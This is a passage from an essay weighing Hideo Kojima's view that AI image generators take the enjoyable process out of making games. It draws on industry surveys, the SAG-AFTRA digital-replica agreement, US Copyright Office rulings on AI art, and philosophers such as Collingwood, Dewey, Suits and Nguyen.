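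The difficulty for young people is getting into the industry. GDC also surveyed about 50 students, and 74% were worried about their prospects. They mentioned the lack of entry-level jobs, competition from experienced workers who had been laid off, and displacement by AI. Of 105 teachers, 87% had seen the state of the industry hurt their students' chances of finding work or expected it to. The samples are small, and the answers measure worry and expectation more than hiring. The effect of AI also can't be separated from that of the layoffs, because a studio that can hire an experienced artist has little need of a beginner, whether or not it uses AI.

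### Whether there are enough idea posts

In 2023, Kojima imagined a game that takes 600 people to make and said AI might let 300 make it. His example can help test whether displaced staff could all move to idea work. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of the 600 come up with ideas and the rest carry them out. If AI takes over 300 of the jobs carrying out ideas, 240 of those jobs remain, along with the 60 idea jobs.

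The other 300 could all keep working if the industry made a second game of the same size. That game would also need 60 people for idea work and 240 for execution, so only one displaced worker in five would move to idea work. The others would do their old kind of job on a different game. Displaced workers would all have to move to idea work, as Kojima says they must, only if AI took over nearly all the execution work. Then 540 people would need idea posts, which would take nine more games at 60 per game.

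The result for staff depends on how many of them count as having ideas. A studio could also give each of those people a narrower job, such as working only on ferries. That might make a better game, but it would use up the savings that made AI attractive.

In the hopeful case, cheaper production leads to more games, and some small teams already describe AI that way. An executive at a young independent studio in California told GDC that AI lets the team achieve more than it otherwise could. A solo developer in Germany argued that AI is fair to use for anything one person and a few freelancers couldn't otherwise manage, because not making the game would be worse. If the game would otherwise not be made, AI has displaced nobody, and one more person is doing idea work.

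There is room for such games in principle. CESA told the ministry that companies are making fewer medium-sized titles as they put their money into the biggest productions, and that the industry is short of highly skilled developers. AI could make medium-sized games affordable to produce again, and some displaced staff could help ease that shortage.

But studios have tended to use the savings from better tools to make games bigger. Although tools have improved greatly over the past decade, the average smartphone game in Japan had 37 people running it in 2025, 4.6 times as many as in 2015, according to Outlook Respawn's *Japan Online Game Survey Finds 100% GenAI Adoption* (2026). That is good news for employment, and it means that efficiency needn't shrink teams, but it doesn't suggest that many more people will become directors.

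More games would also need players with time to play them. The consultancy Bain & Company warns in *Gaming's next winners will be built on player focus* (2026) that AI won't save a game without a clear audience and will only help its makers pursue the wrong idea faster. Some small teams don't want the help. The owner of a Norwegian studio, who has to pay the wages, made the same argument as Kojima, telling GDC that they had no use for tools that make assets because "creating the game is what gives us joy".

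### Learning to have ideas

People also become good at idea work partly by doing routine work. A junior artist who draws thirty ferry ropes learns which ones look heavy, and hears from the art director why the others don't. Years later, that artist can quickly judge somebody else's rope. If a generator draws the ropes, the studio saves the junior's wages but loses one of the ways it trained art directors. The loss would take years to show, because the current art directors are already trained.

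Kojima has also described learning through repeated attempts, though he was talking about players. He told hube that an action game lets the player attempt a jump, fail and try again, and then sets a higher one. He called this a form of training, which is more than repeating an attempt after a failure. A student in Illinois made the same point about school, telling GDC that using AI there would work against the aim of learning how to make games. A beginner could now use AI to skip clumsy drafts like the ones Kojima put on the walls in Tokyo to encourage young people.

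His career is also a counterexample, because he released *Metal Gear* only a year after joining Konami, without first spending a decade carrying out other people's ideas. Teams were tiny then, and a newcomer could follow a decision through every stage and quickly find out whether it worked. AI could bring some of that back. A beginner who can make a whole small game in a month and watch where players get bored may learn more about design than one who spends two years working on ropes in a team of 300.

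The outcome probably depends on how much of the work beginners still do themselves. One teacher in Panama lets students generate code as long as they can explain how and why it works. A studio could make a similar rule for junior artists, but it would have to pay for their slower work. A studio that has just cut its budget has little reason to train people who may leave for a competitor.

### What performers negotiated

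Actors have secured an arrangement, missing from Kojima's two steps, under which studios must ask them and pay them when AI takes over part of their work. SAG-AFTRA, the American union for screen and voice actors, went on strike against major game companies in July 2024, largely over AI, and suspended the strike in June 2025. Its members ratified a new Interactive Media Agreement on 9 July 2025, with about 95% in favour.

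The agreement covers digital replicas, AI copies of a performer's voice or likeness. Before a company uses one, it must disclose its plans and get the performer's consent. It must also pay at least an agreed minimum, which rises to seven and a half times the standard rate if the copy will speak new lines during play, as a chatbot in a character's voice would. Performers can suspend their consent to new material during a strike, which stops companies from replacing them with their copies.

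If an actor had played the ferrywoman under this agreement, the studio could still generate a new line for the character after the recording sessions, but it would need the actor's permission and would have to pay her. She might well lose a day in the studio, and with it the chance to suggest a better reading of the line, so the agreement protects her income and control more than her enjoyment of the work.

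The agreement covers only performers at companies that have signed it, so concept artists, modellers and animators get nothing from it. They would need a contract of their own, and few have a union to negotiate one. In GDC's survey, 82% of respondents in the United States supported unions for game workers, but only 10% belonged to an industry-wide union and 2% to one at their company. Artists would also have more trouble than performers in defining what a company must ask permission to copy, because a voice belongs to one recognisable person, while the ferrywoman's worn right boot came from an artist's guess about somebody else's drawing.

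## Drawing a picture, prompting for one, and directing people who make one

The third step of Kojima's argument is about artists who still have their jobs but now prompt for the pictures they used to draw. Kojima counts drawing as making and finds prompting a bit boring. Yet by his own account he has spent his career telling other people what to make and approving the results, which sounds a lot like prompting. If directing is creation and prompting isn't, the two must differ in more than the fact that a director instructs people.

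### Pencil, brush pen, correction pen

Yoji Shinkawa, Kojima's long-time artist, is best known for his work on the *Metal Gear Solid* games, which began in 1998. He described his method in *Inside the Artwork*, a PlayStation Blog interview from shortly before Square Enix released *Left Alive* on 5 March 2019. He had designed that game's three main characters.

Shinkawa usually starts with many rough sketches, almost doodles, to find the image he is after. He then draws on paper with a pencil or brush pen, scans the drawing and adjusts it in Photoshop. At the time, he used only A4 copy paper, a pencil, a brush pen, Photoshop, and an eraser and correction pen to remove lines. He had recently bought an iPad and drew on it outside work, but he didn't expect to switch completely. He may work differently seven years later.

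The doodles suggest that Shinkawa works out a picture as he draws, rather than copying a finished one from his head. An artist starts with a rough intention and makes a mark, which seldom looks quite as expected, then corrects either the mark or the intention. If a shoulder comes out too high, the character may look nervous, and the artist may decide that's better. This can happen several times a minute. Ink is harder to correct than pencil, so an artist with a brush pen sometimes has to fit the rest of the drawing around a bad line.

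### From words to a picture

Many image generators use a method called diffusion. To build one, developers take a very large collection of captioned pictures and add random noise to them, like the static on an old television. They then train a neural network, a program with a huge number of adjustable values, to estimate how much of each noisy picture is noise, with the caption as a guide. A network that does this well can also start from pure noise and arrive at a picture that nobody has made before. The steps are roughly these:

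1. Software converts the prompt into lists of numbers that represent the words and how they relate to each other. Some systems rewrite the prompt first, as Sookman (2025), in *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI*, notes, so the words they use may not be the ones the person typed.

2. The system fills a grid with random numbers. Different starting noise leads to a different picture, even with the same prompt.

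3. The network estimates the noise in the grid twice, once with the prompt and once without it. The system then exaggerates the difference, so that the picture matches the prompt more closely. Suppose the estimate for one point is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, and the strength setting is 7. The system uses 0.2 + 7 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.9.

4. The system removes part of the estimated noise, makes a new estimate and repeats this, often a few dozen times. The general layout appears first and the fine details last.

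5. A second network turns the cleaned-up grid into a full-size picture.

The person chooses the words, a few settings such as the picture's proportions, and which result to keep. Everything else comes from the starting noise and from patterns in the training pictures. Midjourney, a generator that became popular in 2022, told its users that "anything you leave out will be randomized". The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in a lawsuit over a Midjourney picture, quotes this warning and describes how the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve green owl-shaped jugs that differed in shape, shade and eyes. Midjourney also warned that anyone who asked for a party with "no cake" would probably get a cake.

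Newer generators follow long prompts much better, though they still have gaps to fill.

Image generators handle requests for changes in different ways. Early versions of Midjourney responded to a reworded prompt by generating a new set of pictures without using the old ones. Some models released since early 2025 can revise an existing picture in response to a plain-English request, such as "make her turn around". They often recreate the whole picture, so a face or a street lamp may change even though nobody asked for that. With inpainting, the person marks one area and the generator replaces only that area.

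### A woman in the rain

Suppose an artist needs a picture of a woman waiting in the rain at night for somebody who isn't coming. In the first version, she stands upright under an umbrella and looks as if she is waiting for a bus. She should look about to give up, so her pose has to change. The table lists the decisions in each round when the artist draws the picture and when the artist prompts a current generator for it.

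| Round | The artist decides when drawing | The artist decides when prompting | The generator fills in |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | How large she is, where she looks, how she holds the umbrella, how hard it rains | To write "a woman waiting in the rain at night, brush and ink", and which of four pictures to keep | Her age, face and coat, the street, the light, the umbrella |
| New pose | Which foot takes her weight, how far her shoulders turn, how the coat twists | To ask for her to turn away, and whether the result is close enough | Her feet, her shoulders, the folds of the coat, perhaps a different street lamp |
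| Umbrella | To lower it, and so how wet her hair gets and whether she turns up her collar | To mark the umbrella and ask for it lowered, if the artist thinks of that | Her grip on the handle, her wet hair, the drops on her face |
| Finish | Which lines to ink, which to leave out, when to stop | Whether to try again, when to stop | Every line |

While turning the woman's shoulders, the artist who draws notices that the umbrella's edge now cuts across her face. Lowering the umbrella fixes this and also turns out to be the best idea in the picture, because a woman who no longer bothers to stay dry has clearly given up.

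The artist who prompts might arrive at the same idea. One of the four pictures could happen to show the umbrella hanging from her hand, and the artist would quickly see that this is better. Generators often produce such surprises. But the generator may also place the umbrella behind her head, as many illustrators have done. Its edge then never crosses the face, so the artist has no reason to think about the umbrella.

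Drawing and prompting both involve trying things and judging them, but an artist who prompts makes fewer decisions, each about a whole picture or a large piece of one. An artist who draws can judge a single line before there is a picture to accept or reject. Kojima was describing this experience when he said that the best part of drawing is the drawing itself.

The table makes drawing look more deliberate than it is. An experienced illustrator doesn't think about every fold in a coat, and fills many gaps from habit. For *Left Alive*, Shinkawa started with Leonid because he was used to drawing that type of character. But an artist who draws a fold out of habit can still notice it and change it on the spot.

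### Two pictures at the Copyright Office

American copyright cases are useful evidence of who decides what in an AI picture, because officials have had to examine particular pictures and work out which parts a person contributed.

In the United States, copyright protects only what a human author has made. Courts have refused it for a wildflower garden and rejected a lawsuit filed on behalf of a monkey. In 2025 a federal appeals court applied the same rule to AI in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, where the applicant had named his software, the "Creativity Machine", as the author of a picture. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The law firm Faegre Drinker considers it settled that AI can't be an author (*Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?*, 2026). There is still dispute over how much a person has to do to count as the author when software produces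 the picture.

Jason Allen made *Théâtre d'Opéra Spatial* with Midjourney in 2022. It won first place in the Colorado State Fair's digital art competition, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). Allen entered prompts at least 624 times, and each time Midjourney returned a grid of four images. He eventually picked one image, generated four variations of it and accepted one of those. He then enlarged it, corrected details in Photoshop and enlarged it again.

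Allen's application to register the picture didn't mention AI, but the Copyright Office learned from news coverage that he had used Midjourney. It was willing to register his own changes if he left the generated image out of his claim. He declined, so in December 2022 the Office refused to register any of the picture. It confirmed the refusal twice, the second time in September 2023, according to a timeline by the law firm McBrayer, and Allen sued a year later. He argued that disclosing his prompts could be like explaining a magic trick, which seems far less impressive afterwards. He never gave them to the Office, so officials couldn't compare them with the picture.

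In January 2025, the U.S. Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* that prompts alone don't give a person enough control over the result, at least with the technology then generally available. The Office tested a prompt for a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The generator supplied the cat's breed, colouring, pose and expression, some clothes under the robe, and a human hand that didn't belong there, according to Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*.

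The officials compared revising a prompt to "re-rolling the dice", because it gives the person more results to choose from but no more control over how the system produces them. They accepted that chance plays a part in other art, but thought a painter like Jackson Pollock is still mainly responsible for carrying out the idea, unlike somebody who only prompts. They said their answer might change if prompts ever come to control the result closely. Sookman objects that they were too sweeping in ruling out prompts altogether.

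On 30 January 2025, the day after it released that report, the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*. The picture shows a face like a stained-glass mosaic, with a third eye, flowing yellow hair and a slice of cheese on top. Kent Keirsey, the head of the AI company Invoke, started from a generated image and used inpainting to produce 35 elements within it, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI-generated image received copyright registration based on “selection, coordination, and arrangement”* (2025). The Office had refused the picture in August 2024 but reversed its decision after Invoke sent more evidence, including a time-lapse video of Keirsey at work. It found enough human authorship in the "selection, arrangement, and coordination" of the generated material, according to a letter quoted in PetaPixel's *This is the First-Ever AI Image to Be Granted Copyright Protection*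 (2025).

Invoke (2025) deliberately did not claim the generated pieces, so the registration covers the placement of the cheese on the head but not the generated image of it. *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork* (2025) notes that the registration was also good publicity for a company that makes the software.

Although the outcomes differed, the Office did not treat a generated image as the person's own work in either case. It was prepared to register what Allen had added to his picture, and it registered only what Keirsey had arranged in his.

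The amount of work made no difference. Patry (2025) notes in *Cheese and AI* that Keirsey needed only ten minutes to get from the generated image to the final one, and that the two don't look very different. If he added all 35 elements in that time, he added one about every 17 seconds. Under the Office's reasoning, Allen's 624 prompts count for no more than the seven used to make Tung Tung Sahur, an internet character at the centre of another legal dispute, which Brumfiel (2026) covers in *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art*.

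ChatGPT Is Eating the World calls the Office's distinction between prompting and inpainting a false one, because a person who inpaints also writes prompts. That is a fair point about the law, but in practice marking an area settles where something goes, which words alone often don't. Control over a generated picture seems to be a matter of degree, and the Office has to draw a line somewhere.

These cases support Kojima's view that somebody who prompts for a whole picture leaves most of the visual decisions to the generator. They can't support him on enjoyment, because he is talking about the process, and copyright depends on what a person contributed to the finished product, regardless of effort. The cases leave open the possibility that Allen greatly enjoyed the process.

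The evidence is also getting old. The court had not ruled on Allen's lawsuit by 7 July 2026, when Romano Law wrote about it, and no ruling seems to have followed. Even a clear ruling might not settle the matter for newer software. In its brief, the U.S. Copyright Office points out that nothing in the record suggests Allen's first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the 624th. It also says the case doesn't concern the models released since early 2025 that can edit a picture step by step.

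### Directing through a window

Anyone who has spent weeks with an image generator could object that Kojima has described prompting badly. Kojima said that trying things over and over is what excites him, and Allen tried at least 624 times. According to Allen's lawsuit, quoted by BluPrint, he noted how each word and its position in the prompt affected the result, and learned which instructions had no effect. Somebody who develops a skill through experiment like this is doing more than placing an order and approving what arrives.

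A director also works by instruction and revision. Shinkawa told PlayStation Blog that his brief for *Left Alive* gave each main character's gender and a simple profile. For one of the game's giant robots, he was asked for something that looked powerful, a shorter request than many prompts. He sent in sketches, the producer and the director commented, and he revised them, repeating this three or four times per character. The producer and the director got pictures from Shinkawa much as Allen got them from Midjourney.

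The Copyright Office has similarly compared prompts to instructions for a commissioned artist. It argues that an art collector who describes a painting, rejects several attempts and accepts one hasn't become its author, and that Allen isn't the author of his image for the same reason. By that reasoning, a game director who only describes and approves a drawing isn't its author, even if the studio owns it.

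In their 2025 report, the officials tried to distinguish prompting an AI system from hiring an artist. They argued that a person who hires an artist can oversee the work and understand what the artist contributes. Mondaq's *Copyright Office Solidifies Stance on the Copyrightability of AI-Generated Works* objects that the officials never clearly explain why a person can't oversee an AI system in the same way.

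Kojima's failed attempts to direct his *Death Stranding 2* actors from Tokyo through phones and tablets suggest one explanation. He could presumably give an instruction, watch a take and ask for another, roughly as a person does with an image generator, but he couldn't direct that way.

The video link that solved the problem is called MADO, which means "window" in Japanese. In the DoNews transcript, Kojima says the studio borrowed two sets and put two screens in Tokyo and two in Los Angeles. He compares the device to a giant iPhone and to the "Anywhere Door" in the manga *Doraemon*, which opens onto any place a person wants to go. Through it he could guide actors during a scene, so an actor told to "let it out here" could use the advice in that take instead of waiting for the next one.

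The Supreme Court considered the same kind of direction in 1884, when it upheld the photographer Napoleon Sarony's copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court Denies Artificial Intelligence Authorship Claim for Artwork Copyright*. The printing company he had sued argued that a photograph was the product of a machine. In upholding the copyright, the court credited Sarony with posing Wilde, arranging the costume, draperies and light, and drawing out the expression he wanted. Allen cited an article claiming that Sarony left the staging and the camera to assistants. If that is true, his role was even closer to a film director's, but he was still shaping a scene before there was a picture to judge.

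This reply only partly answers the objection. Kojima said that directing from a distance was difficult, which is different from finding it boring, and some of the difficulty may have come from keeping track of dozens of small screens. He was also talking about directing actors. He can hardly stand beside every modeller and texture artist in the studio, so much of his directing must consist of looking at finished pieces and asking for changes. In that part of the job, he is in much the same position as Allen with a grid of four images.

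Even then, the people who bring him the pieces can ask what he meant and tell him about problems he hasn't seen. Shinkawa finished most of his *Left Alive* designs before anyone could play the game. Once the characters moved, some of their equipment turned out to be in awkward places, and he discussed changes with the production team. Generators built into chatbots can now use an earlier conversation and reply with questions, so this difference is getting smaller.

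MADO is also a machine. Kojima kept the same actors and script, and a better connection let him direct again. A better tool might similarly help people who work with generators.

### Sketching first

Artists can keep more control by giving the generator a drawing. For *Rose Enigma*, the artist Kris Kashtanova drew a mask with roses by hand and fed it into a generator with a prompt. The Copyright Office registered the picture because the drawing was still clearly visible in it. According to Copyright Alliance, the protection covers elements such as the outline of the mask, the position of the nose and mouth, the arrangement of the stems and the placement of four leaves. Kashtanova had to exclude what the generator added, including the realistic, three-dimensional look of the lips and rosebuds and the light and shadow in the background.

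Kashtanova's method keeps the part of the work that Kojima enjoys, since somebody still draws the picture by hand. However, the generator supplied the light in the background, and Kojima singled out lighting on his podcast when he said he had reasons for his choices. A sketch lets an artist keep the pose and the composition, but the generator fills in anything the artist leaves out.

For the woman in the rain, the artist could sketch the turned shoulders and the lowered umbrella and let the generator paint the wet street. If the street lamp shone in the wrong place, the artist could mark it and try again without losing the pose. Some programs update the generated picture almost as fast as the artist draws, so the artist can move the umbrella and watch the light on the woman's coat change. That is closer to what MADO did for Kojima than to waiting for a grid of four images.

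People who defend working with AI tend to describe it as a process in which a person makes creative decisions. Keirsey recorded his decisions and presented them as the reason the picture was his. He has a product to sell, but the video shows him repeatedly returning to the same image and choosing where to work next. Allen had far less control over his tool, which he compares to a camera, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. He argues that luck has always played a part in art and that his picture reflects at least some of his creative decisions.

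The camera comparison is better than critics of AI often allow, since a photographer doesn't draw anything either and may still love the work. It is weaker for Allen's kind of prompting, because a photographer can walk around the subject, wait for the light and see the picture change before taking it, while Allen could only accept Midjourney's output or try again. The comparison fits inpainting and sketch input better, since they let a person change part of a picture and keep the rest.

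Kojima's third step therefore describes one way of using generators, in which a person tells a computer to make something and then to change it. An artist like Shinkawa could keep his doodles and his brush pen and use a generator only for the street behind the figure, though a studio might not let him. An artist who has to deliver forty pictures by Friday will probably skip the sketch, because the generator doesn't need one.

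## Whether the value of making lies in the process

An artist who prompts an AI for pictures instead of sketching them may deliver good work in less time, and players may not notice the difference. Kojima would still see a loss because, in the translation GamesRadar+ quotes, "Getting a finished picture is not what's fun about drawing; it's the process."

### Three claims in one remark

That sentence can support three different claims:

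- People who make things enjoy making them.
- Making has some value besides enjoyment, for example because the maker learns or achieves something.
- A world in which people do less making is a worse one, even if the things in it are just as good.

Kojima clearly says that he enjoys making things, but he is less clear about whether making has any further value. He said that "enjoying the process of creation" is what makes someone a creator, and he called the process the real *monozukuri*. Both remarks describe what counts as creating without explaining why it is good that people create. Someone could agree with him and conclude only that the future will have fewer creators and more free time. He also said, "I don't want a future where that aspect is lost," but he gave no argument that a future with less making would be worse for anyone else.

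If making things is valuable only because it is enjoyable, anything equally enjoyable can replace it. Suppose an artist used to spend 30 hours drawing a set of pictures and now spends three hours prompting an image generator for them. If the studio gives the artist the other 27 hours off, and the artist enjoys them as much as drawing, the artist has lost nothing overall. Anyone who disagrees has to name something that drawing provides and enjoyable time off doesn't. Philosophers had proposed several such things long before image generators existed.

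### Making as finding out

The English philosopher R. G. Collingwood believed that his book *The Principles of Art* (1938) had a practical bearing on the art of his time. Much of the book depends on a distinction between art and craft. *The Meaning of Craft*, an extract from it, defines craft as the power to produce "a preconceived result" by conscious, controlled action. In his account, a craftsman must have a precise plan before carrying it out, so someone with only a rough idea of how big a table will be is not a craftsman. The means are the actions that lead to the result, and the craftsman leaves them behind on reaching it.

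Collingwood also describes how crafts depend on one another. Foresters supply logs to a sawmill, which supplies planks to a joiner, and several firms make the parts of one car. A game studio works in much the same way, with staff passing briefs, concept sheets and meshes to one another. Kojima's division between idea work and execution work resembles Collingwood's distinction between planning and execution. If studio work were pure craft, its process would have little value of its own, and only people who enjoyed the longer process would have reason to regret a shorter one.

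Collingwood thought that an artist begins with a feeling he can't yet identify and finds out what it is by expressing it. First Things' *Art, Craft, Expression* quotes a description of this as "coming to know, through the act of expression". The artist therefore can't have the result in mind beforehand. Collingwood's example is a sculptor who is playing about with clay and finds it turning into a little dancing man.

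Making has a value besides pleasure because it is how the artist comes to understand something. The artist who drew the woman in the rain discovered that she had given up while lowering her umbrella. That discovery would have been worthwhile even if the artist hadn't enjoyed drawing her.

Most real work falls between art and craft. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collingwood's Aesthetics*, an activity can lack any one of Collingwood's marks of craft and still be a craft, but the fewer it has, the less sense it makes to call it one. First Things points out that architecture is too functional for his idea of art and too artistic for his idea of craft. Games are also hard to classify, because a guard in a stealth game has to frighten the player and also walk his route without getting stuck.

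Art doesn't always need an open process, either. *Aesthetic Action*, a philosophical book that discusses the painter Cy Twombly, argues that Twombly might carry out a plan, let the idea emerge as he works, or realise only afterwards what he was doing. He might even find the idea through "chance selection", which seems a lot like picking one picture from the four an image generator offers. Collingwood's theory also gives no special reason to insist on a pencil, since somebody who rewrites a prompt for weeks may also be finding out what they want to express. The danger is that they settle for something attractive that the generator happened to offer without ever finding out.

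In *Art as Experience* (1934), the American philosopher John Dewey distinguished means that stay outside the result from means that become part of it. A traveller on business would gladly skip the journey, but someone travelling for pleasure would have nothing left without it. Colours are means of the second kind, because the painting consists of them.

Dewey described making as a rhythm of doing and undergoing. A painter puts down a stroke, sees how it changed the picture, and lets that guide the next one. When this goes well, the parts connect and build towards a conclusion, unlike most everyday experience. A person using an image generator also acts and then looks, but often can't tell which word caused which change. Jason Allen had to keep notes on his prompts to work that out.

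Dewey objected to work in which people have no say and no interest in what they produce, not to machinery itself. He thought that a mechanic who cares about doing the job well and is fond of his tools is engaged in it as an artist is. By that standard, an artist could use AI and still have a satisfying job, as long as the artist can follow how each decision changes the picture.

### Choosing the slow way

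The philosopher Bernard Suits offered a different reason to value the process. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles." The easiest way to get a golf ball into a hole is to carry it there, but golfers accept a rule that makes them use a club because without the rule there would be no golf.

Suits then imagined a utopia in which machines provide everything. One of its inhabitants gets bored and starts building houses, although anyone there can have a house just by asking. His carpentry is a kind of game, since he has chosen a less efficient means for the sake of the activity. Suits thought such games would be the only thing left to do, and he regarded that life as an ideal. But the book also includes an uneasy vision in which some inhabitants can't bear the thought that they are only playing, so they convince themselves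 that houses built by people are better than houses built by machines.

In 2015, drawing by hand was a normal way for an illustrator to make a picture. If a generator on the same computer can produce an equally good one in a minute, drawing by hand starts to resemble the carpentry in Suits's utopia. The illustrator may enjoy it as much as before, but no longer knows that somebody needed the drawing. Kojima's talk of enjoyment doesn't account for that loss.

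C. Thi Nguyen, a philosopher at the University of Utah, develops Suits's idea in his book *Games: Agency as Art*. He describes "striving play", in which a person takes up a goal for the sake of the struggle to reach it. Such a player really tries to win, but may refuse to read a strategy guide that would make winning easy. In *How Much Are Games Like Art?*, Hurka (2022) says the book's main claim is that much of the value of play comes from the aesthetic experience of one's own agency, or choosing and acting.

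Nguyen (2020), in *The Arts of Action*, extends this beyond games. In what he calls the object arts, such as novels and paintings, the artist gives the work its beauty and the audience finds it there. In the process arts, somebody designs something that prompts other people to act, and the beauty appears in their actions. When a climbing route brings out a graceful movement, he writes, "it is I who am graceful". One of his examples is The Angler, a climb consisting of tiny shifts of balance that is fascinating to do and extremely boring to watch. He doesn't count that against it. In *Defending Games*, a reply to Hurka and other critics, Nguyen argues that people underrate games because they look for value where the traditional arts have taught them to look.

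The grace in Nguyen's examples is more than a pleasant feeling. A tennis player can be wrong about whether a serve was graceful, and a drug that produced the same delight wouldn't improve the serve. In an earlier essay, *Games and the Good* (2006), Hurka proposed another value, that of achieving something difficult even if the goal is trivial. AI might not reduce that value much, because when it makes some things easy, people may attempt harder ones. For example, someone who could only draw single pictures might try to make an animated film alone.

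Nguyen's theory fits playing Kojima's games better than it fits making them. A game designer arranges obstacles so that the player's choices and movements will feel good, which makes games a process art. But Nguyen points out that the people who make a film are all trying to put certain qualities into the finished film. The scriptwriter isn't trying to make the crew's work beautiful. The same must be true of most people who make games, including those at Kojima's studio.

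Nguyen thinks that some artists care about the people who carry out their instructions. He suspects from his own piano playing that Beethoven didn't care at all what his music was like to play, but he finds that elegant melodies in Chopin's pieces often feel elegant in the hands and agonised chords twist the fingers. A director could likewise give each person in a studio a task worth doing for itself. Kojima wanted to make music together with his musicians, which is a step in that direction, but he hasn't described the studio's other work that way.

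Nguyen's discussion of tools also bears on Kojima's claim that AI continues what Photoshop and word processors began. Nguyen supposes that Paul Beatty wrote his novel *The Sellout* in Microsoft Word, but argues that nothing in Word accounts for the book's wildness or bitterness. An image generator, however, does account for the coat, the street and the light in a picture of a woman in the rain. Kojima noticed this difference when he said the tool had turned into an executor.

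### Kits, jigsaws and drawings

Kojima's comparison with model kits, jigsaw puzzles and Lego is a better argument than it first appears. A kit produces the same model whoever builds it, so the builder's contribution to the result can't be the attraction. Many people still buy kits, and would feel cheated if the model came already assembled. They are doing what Suits described, choosing the longer way because they want to do it. Collingwood's idea of craft fits a kit almost perfectly, but it doesn't explain why people choose to spend their time building one.

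The examples differ in how much they leave open, though, and a drawing leaves open far more than a kit.

| Activity | Fixed before the maker starts | What the maker has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Model kit or Lego set with instructions | The finished shape and the order of the steps | How to do each step neatly |
| Jigsaw puzzle | The finished picture | Where each piece goes |
| Loose Lego bricks | The shapes of the bricks | What to build, and how |
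| Clay pot | Usually what kind of pot it will be | Its exact shape |
| Drawing | A rough intention | What the picture will be |

The kit analogy understates what drawing does. Somebody who buys an assembled kit misses the building but gets the same model, whereas somebody who skips the drawing gets a different picture, perhaps one in which the woman in the rain still holds up her umbrella. Kojima could therefore have argued that the process matters for the picture as well as for the artist.

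However, that argument would depend on how good AI is. If drawing matters because it leads to better pictures, that reason disappears once a generator produces pictures that are just as good. The pleasure of building a kit doesn't depend on AI's quality, since the factory could always have built a neater one. Kojima's worry about enjoyment is therefore easiest to defend when he talks about Lego, and his worry about creation is strongest when he talks about composing, where the composer works out what the music will be by trying things out.

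Kits also raise a problem for the philosophers who stress freedom. Nguyen cites the food writer John Thorne, who thinks that following a recipe painstakingly may produce a better dish but makes cooking much less rich. Improvising gives the cook more to decide, though the dish is slightly worse. On that view, a kit with 600 numbered steps should be dreary, but many people find it delightful. They may like handling the parts, watching the thing grow, or being certain that it will work. Psychologists have used Lego in experiments on what makes such work feel worthwhile.

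But the builder has also chosen the kit and can take a break at any time. A worker who assembles the same model for the four hundredth time, against the clock, goes through the same steps with much less pleasure. Enjoying the process also depends on who sets the pace and whether the work still holds any surprises. A studio can rush its staff and give them repetitive work without using any AI.

### Chess computers and paid work

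The obvious objection is that AI doesn't stop anyone from drawing. People still play chess, even though IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Nguyen's account explains why. Chess players experience an elegant solution emerging in their own minds, and a computer that finds a better move doesn't take that away. AI likewise doesn't take away the experience of drawing from people who do it as a hobby.

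The comparison with chess applies less well to someone who draws for a living. Nobody needs checkmates outside the game, so a machine that produces them puts nobody out of work. The rules forbid players to consult a computer during a game, and people who follow tournaments want to see humans compete. A studio that needs a picture of a ferrywoman by a certain date usually has no rule against using AI, and the employer decides how the artist will make it.

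An artist who prompts all day at work can still draw in their free time, but for far fewer hours. Drawing for 30 hours a week over 46 working weeks comes to 1,380 hours a year. Drawing for three hours every weekend comes to 156, about a ninth as much. Some of the pleasure Kojima describes also depends on skill, which is hard to build or keep with so little practice.

Computers changed chess more than the objection suggests, because top players now use them to prepare openings and memorise long sequences of moves. In 1996, the former champion Bobby Fischer presented a version of chess that shuffles the pieces on the back row, which makes memorised openings useless. Magnus Carlsen, the strongest player of recent years, has promoted it. The shuffle brought back some of the working-out at the board that players had missed. Artists could adopt a similar rule, as the Norwegian studio owner who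 has no use for tools that make assets already has. That studio's work takes longer as a result, and its competitors may not be willing to spend the extra time.

Employers decided how artists worked long before AI, and many artists had already given up slower methods they liked and turned to photographs and ready-made textures. Generative AI adds to this old pressure to work faster. Kojima is one of the few people in the industry who can resist it, because he runs his studio and sets its schedules. He has called shorter schedules a good thing, but he may have to accept longer ones if he wants his artists to keep the enjoyable part of their work.

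### What the audience receives

Players who buy a game don't receive the pleasure its makers had in making it. Nguyen says similarly that, as things stand, the dancers finding a ballet performance thoroughly unpleasant isn't a valid criticism of it. Artists' boredom likewise doesn't make a game worse unless it shows in the game.

Kojima answers by distinguishing creation from producing "goods", for which he thinks the efficient way is enough. That concedes most of the point, because he doesn't say that players would get a worse game, only that its makers would no longer be creating in his sense. A player who wants a good game has no particular reason to mind. Kojima also judges games by what they do for players. According to もぐ水, he told the reporters that he wants what people experience over hundreds of hours in a game to be useful in their own lives as well as fun. An AI-made game could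 in principle do that too.

The makers' enjoyment still counts, because they are people who spend much of their lives at work. A factory can make good shoes and still be a bad place to work. But counting enjoyment doesn't automatically favour the makers. If each of 300 artists lost 1,380 enjoyable hours a year for four years, which is a generous estimate, the total loss would be about 1.66 million hours. If the game has five million players, AI would only have to give each of them another twenty minutes of equal enjoyment to make up for it.

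The sum uses invented numbers and treats every hour as equal, which few people would accept when the losses fall on such a small group. But it shows why the claim that making has some further value matters so much to Kojima's argument. If only the total amount of fun counts, a large enough audience will nearly always outweigh the people who made the game. His argument is stronger if the artists also lose a way of understanding things, or a chance to be good at something difficult, because another twenty minutes of play doesn't replace those. Some players may also care how a game was made, regardless of what it is like to play.

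### His own pleasure or everyone's

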